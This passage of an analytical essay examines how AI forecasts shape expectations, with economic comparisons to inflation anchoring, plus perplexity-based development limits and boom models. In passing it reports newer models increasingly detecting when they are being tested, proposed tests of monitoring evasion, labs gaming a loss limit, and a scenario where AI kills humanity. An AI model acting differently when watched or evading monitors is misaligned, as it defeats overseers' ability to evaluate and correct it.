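The Nasdaq index rose by 1.1% on the Tuesday. Claims Journal (2026) credits some of the recovery to Anthropic's announcement that it planned to form partnerships, which suggested that Claude would work with existing businesses rather than displace them. One would expect a rebound if investors had put too much weight on a noisy public signal. But the index is weak evidence about the individual companies, and the announcement might also have reassured investors who had found the memo persuasive.

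### *AI 2027*

CitriniResearch attached no probability to its scenario. The AI Futures Project came much closer to a prediction with *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI takes over its programming and then its research during 2027, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing with an AI it has reason to distrust, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds AI that obeys, giving a small group of people enormous power.

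The project called the scenario its best guess and published separate supporting forecasts on subjects such as computing power and how soon AI would automate coding. This made the scenario more useful, because readers could dispute its assumptions one at a time, but it also made the whole story easy to read as a forecast.

The year in the title caused particular confusion. The project later explained that 2027 had been its most likely single year for AGI and that its median dates were somewhat later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with a lower chance in each later year. 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 80% chance that AGI comes later, and the median is 2030.

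The rest of the story is even less likely. If a scenario includes ten further events, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A forecaster can therefore think that each step is likely but that the whole sequence is not.

Some prominent readers treated the scenario partly as a prediction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it as a "scenario-type prediction", while adding that nobody has a crystal ball. The project has continued to compare real events with the scenario. Such comparisons are a sensible way to use a scenario, but they encourage people to treat its dates as deadlines and any later revision as a failed prediction.

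The best-known government official to have read Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario is the US vice president, JD Vance, who mentioned it in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. One of the scenario's endings is a warning about this kind of race with China. Vance was clearly interested in the subject, but nothing in the interview suggests that the scenario changed his policy.

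### Forecasts in official hands

Officials often mention forecasts that do not affect their decisions. Showing that a forecast changed a decision requires evidence of what officials would have decided without it. Speeches rarely contain this evidence, but two versions of a budget projection or the minutes of a meeting might.

On 24 February, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller said that the CitriniResearch memo overstated AI's effect on employment, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the memo "science fiction". It had become so widely known that officials had to take a position on it, but neither man announced any change of policy.

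Another governor, Lisa Cook, spoke about AI and unemployment the same day. Her *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026) mentioned no outside AI forecast. Fed governors were considering mass unemployment from AI before the memo appeared. Cook had said in a speech on 4 February that AI might destroy jobs before it created new ones, and on 17 February Michael Barr had described three possible futures, including a "jobless boom", according to Fortune (2026).

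Cook's argument explains how an expectation about AI could lead a central bank to make a different decision on interest rates in response to the same unemployment figure. Central banks usually cut rates when unemployment rises, because it tends to mean that the economy has spare capacity. If AI is making workers redundant while output grows strongly, there may be no spare capacity, and a rate cut would push up inflation without bringing those jobs back.

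She also thought that the neutral (or natural) interest rate might be higher than before the pandemic because of spending on data centres. The rate could fall again once AI had made the economy more productive, or if more income went to wealthy people, who save more of it. In the discussion afterwards, Cook said that the Fed already included AI in its forecasts in this way. This is the clearest case here of AI entering an official projection, but the Fed can already observe data-centre spending, so including it requires no view about AGI. Cook thought AI might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity figures, according to ArcaMax.

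Other members of the committee that sets interest rates said less about AI. A table of their remarks by Yardeni Research (2026) lists five of that year's voters who had not addressed AI in public during the period it covers. It also summarises a November 2025 speech by the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, on whether AI threatened financial stability. He said that 30% of the Fed's market contacts had named a turn in sentiment about AI as an important risk. Their worry that other investors would change their minds is a higher-order belief. Jefferson thought AI companies were in better shape than internet companies had been in the late 1990s, because they had earnings and little debt.

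Governments can also use forecasts to defend policies they already have. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers published a report on measures that might predict AI's effect on the economy. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the report compared the possible growth gap between countries to that of the Industrial Revolution and presented the president's AI policies as important to American success. The forecast and the policy came from the same White House, so there is little reason to conclude that one led to the other.

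An AI forecast could matter most in budget projections, because a budget office has to choose a number for productivity growth. Acemoglu's very low estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth and Aghion and Bunel's much higher one imply very different tax revenues. An office that adopted either estimate would be basing a decision on an AI forecast, even if its report never mentioned AGI. But to attribute a change in the projection to the forecast, a researcher would have to compare the new productivity assumption with the old one and separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as those in immigration or investment.

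### Forecasters with something to sell

The most widely heard AI forecasts come from the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That May, he warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. LEAP's median expert in 2025 expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030.

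Company leaders benefit when investors, customers and potential employees expect rapid progress. They would probably be optimistic in public whatever they had seen in private, so their forecasts are less informative even if they never lie.

Suppose you give a 30% chance to very capable AI arriving soon. A company leader would say it is coming soon in 95% of cases where that is true, but also in 80% of cases where it is false, so hearing the leader say it should raise your probability only to about 34%. An outside researcher with less information but no commercial interest would say it in 60% of cases where it is true and 20% where it is false, so hearing it from the researcher should raise your probability from 30% to about 56%. If the leader unexpectedly said that progress had stalled, that would be stronger evidence than the leader's usual prediction, and your probability should fall from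 30% to about 10%.

An AI company leader's inside knowledge can outweigh this problem if their statements vary with what they know. Leaders see models months before the public does, and they know how much computing power they have ordered. A leader who predicts that AI will do a specific task by a specific date is also easier to hold to account than one who says that AI will change everything.

A chief executive who predicts mass unemployment invites regulation and public anger, but also signals to investors that the product can replace workers. The warning therefore isn't clearly against the company's interest, which weakens the case for finding it more credible than a promise.

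So far, company leaders' forecasts seem to deserve more trust on capabilities than on the economy. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. When Todd scored recent forecasts, he found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had expected too little progress. But US unemployment was still 4.2% in August 2026, although Amodei's warning covers several more years. Seeing a model early doesn't help its maker predict how quickly hospitals and banks will reorganise.

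Investors seem to take company statements seriously when they concern a particular product. Anthropic's post about COBOL helped push IBM's shares down 13% in a day, and its remarks about partnerships helped other shares recover the next day. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, investors were reacting partly to claims about how cheaply DeepSeek had trained R1. The main price moves came only after outsiders had analysed the release, which is encouraging because the company had an interest in being believed.

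A biased forecast can affect prices even when every trader corrects for the bias. Suppose they all know that a chief executive's dates are always two years too early, and each adds two years. A trader who doubts that the others have done the same will still act partly on the uncorrected date.

### Asking a panel what it will say

Traders have to guess what others will think, and LEAP deliberately asked its panellists to do something similar. In 2025 it asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. LEAP's report at first presented these figures as the chances that each scenario would happen.

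LEAP asks in this roundabout way because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A vote of the panel will at least produce a number, so LEAP can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. It will settle its AGI question in a similar way.

An expected share of votes differs from a probability. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, Yarrow Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not could reasonably answer 100%.

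With AI progress, the panel may be divided whatever happens. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, s the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if it happens, and m the share that will mistakenly choose it if it doesn't. Then:

expected share = p × s + (1 − p) × m

Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 15% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't, should answer 30%. Someone who gives it a 50% chance, but expects only 60% to recognise it and nobody to choose it wrongly, should also answer 30%. LEAP didn't ask panellists for these expected percentages, so it can't recover either person's probability from the answer. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given their own probability, which makes the average even harder to interpret.

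Bouchard first published the criticism on 14 November 2025, and it grew over the following weeks. It began as a complaint that such an ambitious slow scenario might lead respondents to think of rapid change as normal. As evidence that wording matters, Bouchard cited a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage, but at 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

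Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that the extinction survey showed how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, and was weaker evidence about questions like LEAP's. He also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The wording "best matching" was meant to cover progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and he agreed to add it to the results. He defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but by 2 December the team had changed that too. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

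The corrected sentence was accurate, but it didn't include the number most readers wanted. Karger and colleagues asked for that number directly in their Chicago Fed study, but nobody can score the answers until people agree on which scenario came true.

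## What could keep shared expectations stable

Economists have a simple way to check whether long-run inflation expectations are anchored, that is, unmoved by temporary shocks. After each new inflation figure, they compare the surprise with the change in people's long-run expectations, and then fit a straight line:

change in long-run expectation = a + b × surprise

The surprise is the published figure minus what forecasters had predicted just beforehand. If the slope, b, is close to zero, people treat surprising inflation as temporary. The table shows four releases in two imaginary countries, in percentage points.

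| Surprise in inflation | Change in long-run expectation, country A | Change in long-run expectation, country B |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.02 | +0.25 |
| −0.2 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| +0.2 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| −0.4 | −0.03 | −0.20 |

The slope is about 0.05 in country A and 0.5 in country B. If an oil shock pushes inflation three points above the forecasts, people in country A raise their long-run expectation by about 0.15 points, and people in country B by about 1.5 points.

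### How inflation expectations did on the test

Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson published a well-known version of this test in 2010. They used bond prices to estimate the inflation that investors expected far in the future, and checked whether it moved when economic news surprised forecasters. It moved a lot in the United States, which had no official inflation target until 2012. In Britain it moved until 1997 and then almost stopped.

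Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, but politicians set interest rates until a new government gave the Bank of England that power in 1997. Other things changed too, but investors seem to have needed both a published target and confidence that someone would raise rates when doing so was unpopular.

The inflation of 2021 to 2023 was a much harder test. US inflation rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to 9.1% in June 2022. In the University of Michigan's household survey, the median forecast for the coming year rose from 3% to a peak of 5.4%, while the median for the next five to ten years stayed close to 3%. Professional forecasters raised their ten-year forecast from a little over 2% to almost 3%, then lowered it again. Part of the increase occurred because a ten-year average includes the high inflation of the first year or two.

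The Federal Reserve responded to even small signs of drift in inflation expectations. In June 2022 an early reading from the Michigan survey put households' long-run expectation at 3.3%. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, called this "quite eye-catching", and the Fed raised rates by 0.75 points that week instead of the 0.5 it had signalled. Michigan later revised the reading to 3.1%. By July 2023 the Fed had raised its main rate from near zero to above 5%.

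### Three reasons an expectation may hold still

Households' long-run inflation expectations were very steady, which is a little puzzling because few Americans know the Fed's target. Households had noticed the news, since their forecasts for the coming year nearly doubled. Perhaps their long-run expectations didn't move much because they had lived through decades in which high inflation never lasted. A slope near zero can have quite different causes, and the table shows how to tell them apart.

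| Why the long-run expectation is steady | What happens after one surprising figure | What would change the long-run expectation |
|---|---|---|
| People trust someone to enforce a target | The short-run forecast moves and the long-run forecast doesn't | News that the enforcer can't or won't act |
| People haven't noticed the news | Neither forecast moves | Hearing the news |
| People agree on a well-supported trend | The short-run forecast moves and the long-run forecast moves slightly | Several surprises in the same direction |

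Demographers' forecasts of the number of 70-year-olds in 2040 are an example of agreement on a trend. They agree without anyone enforcing the number because the people who will be 70 then are already 56, and death rates change slowly.

A steady expectation can be wrong in all three cases. An enforcer may lose the power or the will to act, and a trend may change. People who haven't noticed the news may be right, but only by luck. Trust in an enforcer has the advantage that somebody is working to make the expectation come true.

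### AI forecasts on the same test

Nobody has enough data to run this regression on AI forecasts, but a rough comparison suggests that AI researchers' forecasts are unanchored. Sarma and colleagues compare Katja Grace's 2023 survey with her 2022 survey, which preceded ChatGPT. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

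With inflation, the most distant expectations should move least, but here the most distant date moved most. The remaining wait fell from 38 years to 24 for the earlier milestone and from 142 to 93 for the later one. Both waits shrank by roughly a third, as if the researchers now expected everything to happen about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

A short-run surprise should change the forecast date of an AI milestone more than it changes a long-run inflation forecast, because a change in the speed of progress adds up over every remaining doubling. If a milestone is eight doublings away and the doubling time falls from 5.5 months to 4, the date comes forward by a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about 1.5 years earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the change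 to coding agents improving faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. So large a response to one surprising inflation figure would be alarming, but it may be reasonable for AI because nobody is working to bring progress back to its old rate.

Other AI forecasts hardly moved over nine months. About three-quarters of LEAP's panellists stayed within one level of their first answer about AI's effect on society, and the public's average barely changed. Nobody enforces a target for these expectations, so a target can't explain why the public's stayed stable. The public either missed the news or was unpersuaded by it. Asking the same people a short-run question more than once would help to show which.

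LEAP's experts do follow the news, and their forecasts look more like agreement on a trend. But they seem to have based their time-horizon forecasts on an old trend that AI had already outpaced. The median forecast of 2.5% growth, which economists and AI company employees shared, is much better supported by more than a century of American growth. It will still be wrong if AI has the effects that the boldest forecasters expect.

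### Trend lines

A trend line is the most obvious thing for AI forecasters to agree on, but the measure behind it can stop tracking progress. This happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models published in 2020. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it and that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. A straight line through those scores reaches 100% during 2024, but scores rose slowly to around 90% and companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

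METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can measure it accurately only if it has enough tasks that the AI system fails, and it runs out of those as AI improves. According to Understanding AI, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress.

Revising the measure can also change the trend, even when AI itself hasn't changed. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its measure with version 1.1, which showed a faster trend. This was one reason the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines that spring. Statistical agencies also revise their price indices, but those revisions rarely change anyone's view of inflation five years ahead.

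Sometimes the trend itself changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index started to grow 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. Someone who had trusted the index's old trend would have expected two years of progress by April 2026 and seen almost four years' worth at the old rate. Forecasters who agree that progress sped up can still disagree about which of the two trends to extend.

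### Definitions, panels and lab reports

Fixed definitions of milestones should help, since forecasters can't quietly change what they are forecasting. But a precise definition helps little if nobody can measure precisely whether AI has met it.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already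 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Repeated panels keep the question the same, so a change in the answers can't come from the wording. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same milestone can move researchers' dates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year shift between the two surveys. A panel's answers can still change for other reasons, though, and if most of its members read the same METR report, their forecasts may all move together.

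Lab reports on research speed-up come closest to what forecasters want to know, but they have been the least steady. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that published estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic rose from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 and then 1.9 within weeks. The last rise came from including recent internal models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the company had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

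METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the estimate of 1.9 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, as Sam McCandlish accepted in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that Anthropic withheld the details partly for commercial reasons and partly because rivals could use them to speed up their own research. This is a serious problem for any measure of research speed, because the evidence that would convince outsiders may also help competitors. Price statistics don't have this problem, so agencies can publish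 their methods in full.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that might be safer to publish: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

### A limit measured in perplexity

None of these measures is a target, because nobody promises to keep AI progress in line with them. In late 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would be closer to targets. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough.

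*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model gave the actual next two tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is equivalent on average to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is 1.39 for the worse model and 0.69 for the better one.

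OpenAI measures this on its internal code after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and GPT-4 reached 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), began to solve major open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2), but doesn't know what they will be.

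The best argument for perplexity is that it stays useful for longer than a benchmark. Researchers have used it from GPT-2 to the present, while benchmark exams from 2020 are now useless. It also applies whether people or AI systems do the research. But it would be an odd number to plan around. A union can put a 2% inflation target straight into a wage claim, but a hospital that knows AI's loss will stay above 0.70 still knows very little about which jobs AI will be able to do.

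Forecasters who judged recent AI progress only by the perplexity of OpenAI's models would also have wrongly concluded that it had nearly stopped. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In that time, reasoning models arrived and AI went from failing almost all of FrontierMath's problems to solving 40% of them.

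Comparing losses between labs is difficult too. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their losses per token would be 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the page's length in bytes would remove this difference, but labs would still need to test on the same text. Microsoft showed that this is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and the same division into tokens. It reported a loss of 0.819.

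### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as a limit.

First, it ignores *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

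| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was 12 points more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit needs an upper bound on capabilities, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives a lower bound "but not an upper bound".

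Kaplan's second objection is that labs could cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a lab could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. For example, it might leave much of the code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later.

The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In its own tests, models with more pretraining also scored somewhat better on alignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan warned that these scores are hard to interpret because newer models more often detect that they are being tested.

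The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 shows that a limit on loss alone wouldn't work. But Pachocki had already named this weakness and proposed using other measurements too, so the two men disagree less than the headlines suggested. The objection about cheating is harder to answer. A central bank can't improve its record by changing how inflation is calculated, because statistical agencies do the calculation. But under a perplexity limit, each lab would probably choose its training methods and report its own result.

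Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to cheat on than one, but they are also harder to base plans on, particularly when their results conflict.

### What would make people plan around a limit

Even a capability limit that worked perfectly would give people less information than an inflation target, which lets them predict roughly what inflation will be. With a limit, they would know only what AI won't do yet, and they would still have to guess when labs will meet the conditions for lifting it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the limits should change as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow.

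Still, "not yet" would be useful to many planners if they believed it. Suppose a college designing a three-year course sees a 30% chance that, without a limit, AI will pass some level before the first students graduate. If the college is 90% sure that a limit will hold until then, the chance drops to 3%, and it can more or less ignore the possibility. If it is only 20% sure, the chance is 24%, and its plans should hardly change.

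To be that sure, the college would first need to know what the limit is. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. He gives one example of a milestone, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Without an agreed test, labs under commercial pressure could declare the milestone met.

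Someone outside the labs would also have to measure the loss, using text that the labs haven't seen. Loss has an advantage over Kaplan's alternatives because it falls fairly predictably during training, while a capability score comes only after the model exists. An inspector tracking loss could therefore see a model approaching the limit and stop the run.

Voluntary pauses show why outside inspection matters. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other labs had comparable standards. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. This is slightly overstated, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay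 of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But investors can't tell from a prospectus whether the pause was long enough, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

A slowdown requires somebody with the power to stop a company that wants to continue. Dario Amodei argued on 30 November that only law can ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He proposed, among other things, that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with 14 days. A waiting period is easier to check than a capability, since checking it requires only a date and access to the company's records. But it limits the pace of AI progress only loosely, because a lab could make a larger advance with each model.

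A law in one country might also fail if developers elsewhere carried on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. So a slowdown in the United States would probably slow Chinese labs too. That makes an American limit more credible, but the effect wouldn't last many years, since Chinese labs could still make progress of their own.

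Even then, people would probably not fully trust a limit on AI until they saw it stop a company that was close to a valuable advance. The Bank of Japan, for example, adopted a 2% inflation target in 2013 and promised to reach it in about two years. It missed the target for most of the next decade, and long-run inflation expectations stayed below 2%.

### When no anchor is better

Britain's experience with a fixed exchange rate suggests that an imperfect anchor for expectations can be worse than none. In October 1990 the government promised to keep the pound close to a set value in German marks. On 16 September 1992, as investors sold pounds, it raised interest rates from 10% to 12%, announced a further rise to 15%, and abandoned the promise that evening. The pound fell by more than 10% within weeks. A British company that had borrowed in marks because the exchange rate seemed safe suddenly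 owed much more in pounds. If it had expected the exchange rate to move, it might have borrowed less or bought insurance.

A false anchor for AI could do similar harm. If governments and colleges all planned on a limit that labs were quietly getting around, they would all be wrong at once and would have had less reason to watch for signs of trouble. The damage could be greater than if each had made its own poor forecast, because some of those forecasts would have erred in the other direction and because people tend to give widely shared numbers too much weight.

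A weak measure shouldn't be treated as a promise, but it can still be worth publishing. Zvi thinks perplexity misses at least half the picture but still finds it highly useful because it shows whether pretraining is speeding up. If nobody published such figures, people would rely more on company leaders and vivid stories, and their expectations wouldn't become more cautious.

Planners can also get some stability without agreeing on a date. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which evidence would prompt a planner to reconsider. Their examples are AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. A ministry could then keep its plan through several months of changing forecasts and still know when to abandon it. But it would need figures it could trust, and for now the figure for the share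 of Anthropic's research that AI performs comes from the company itself.

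## When an expectation helps to make itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a healthy bank whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They all rush to withdraw their savings, and by the end of the week it really is insolvent. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it come true. Depositors who predict a bank failure may cause it, unlike astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet, who don't affect its orbit. Merton added that the prophet will then point to the failure as proof of having been right all along.

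An expectation is *self-fulfilling* if it comes true because people act on it, and would not otherwise have come true. To test for this, Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks what would have happened if people had believed something else. Suppose a bank fails after a rumour that it will. If it would have survived had depositors stayed calm, the rumour caused the failure. If it would have failed anyway, the rumour was accurate but not self-fulfilling.

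Merton's own example, a bank run that ruins a solvent bank, seems to be rarer than its fame suggests. Biggs reviews research on American bank panics, including the Chicago panic of 1932, on which Merton based his story. Runs forced some sound banks to stop paying out temporarily, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. The banks that failed had mostly been weaker beforehand. Large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their confidence in the sound ones.

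### A project that needs believers

Suppose investors will fund an AI project if they think it has more than a 40% chance of success. Its chance is 20% if few of them fund it and 60% if many do, because money buys computing power and staff. If investors expect 20%, few fund it, so their estimate is correct. An estimate of 60% would also be correct, because many would then fund it. Investors in either situation could check their estimate against the facts and find no error.

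This works only because 40% lies between the two chances of success. If the project had a 45% chance even with little money, well-informed investors would fund it anyway. If it had only a 35% chance even when fully funded, optimists might fund a few such projects, but the results would soon disappoint them.

More generally, let b be the chance of success that investors expect, and F(b) the chance the project really has when they all expect b. A belief confirms itself when:

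F(b) = b

Two stable beliefs of this kind can exist only if, somewhere between them, raising the expected chance of success by one percentage point raises the real chance by more than one point. Suppose the minimum chance of success that each investor requires is spread evenly between 30% and 50%. Within that range, raising the expected chance by one point brings in another 5% of the investors, which adds two points to the real chance. If investors start by expecting 41%, the real chance is 42%, which attracts more of them, and the real chance climbs to 60%. If they start by expecting 39%, the real chance falls to 20%.

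If the investors instead differ much more, with requirements spread evenly from 0% to 100%, each extra percentage point of belief raises the chance by only 0.4 points. The chance settles at one in three, whatever people believed at first. Optimism can still speed up such a project, but it can't sustain itself.

Expected inflation is a borderline case because, in the Phillips curve, an extra percentage point of expected inflation adds exactly one point to actual inflation. Share prices also respond strongly to belief. Card and delivery shares fell after the CitriniResearch memo, and the fall required only that enough people sell. AI capabilities probably respond much less, because money has to be spent on chips, and the chips used for research, before capabilities improve.

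### Caballero's model of an AI boom

The economist Ricardo Caballero has worked out how belief in AI could change a whole economy. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Investors expect high returns from AI equipment, so they value it at more than it costs to build.
2. Companies respond by building more.
3. The equipment does work that people used to do, and the income from that work goes to its owners.
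4. The owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer.
5. More saving lowers the interest rate, which makes it cheaper to keep a large stock of equipment.

The 24 June version includes numbers that Caballero chose only to illustrate the model. With those numbers, the model has three levels of capital (buildings and machines as well as AI equipment) at which the economy could in principle remain unchanged.

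| | Low | Threshold | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, where the low state is 100 | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Wages, where the low state is 100 | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 65% | 62% |

With 5% more capital than in the low state, capital earns 2.86% a year after wear and tear, but its owners want 2.96%, so they let some of it wear out without replacing it. With 20% more capital than in the low state, it still earns 2.86%, because AI keeps adding the equivalent of new workers to use the other machines. The owners are now wealthier and want only 2.73%, so they build more. Growth stops at the high state because the economy runs out of data, power or ways to use more AI.

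A high valuation is therefore only temporary in this model. The market values a machine at the same multiple of its cost in both the low and the high state, but the high state has more machines.

### What changed in June

In the January draft, investors who reasoned correctly could move the economy from the low state to the high one. If they became optimistic together, share prices jumped, companies invested, and lower interest rates eventually justified the prices. If they lost confidence partway through, prices fell, investment stopped and the economy slid back. This is the funding example applied to a whole economy, and Caballero called it a "possibility argument", not evidence about actual share prices. The draft of 13 May still included this mechanism.

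The conclusion had changed by the 11 June version. The high state still exists, but investors who reason correctly never start the boom, because no sequence of correct prices leads from the low state to the high one. Such a sequence begins only once capital has passed the threshold, and for capital to reach it, investors have to overestimate the returns for a while.

The change probably comes from how the model treats spending by the owners of capital. The earlier drafts used a simplified rule for this spending during the boom, while the June version calculates what the owners can afford after paying for the investment. If a detail like this determines whether a boom in the model can be fully self-fulfilling, we can't learn much from the model about whether the real boom is.

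In the newer versions, everything depends on how long the overvaluation lasts. Investors start by believing in an extra yearly return, x₀, that doesn't exist, and they give up the belief gradually as evidence comes in:

x = x₀ / (1 + ht)

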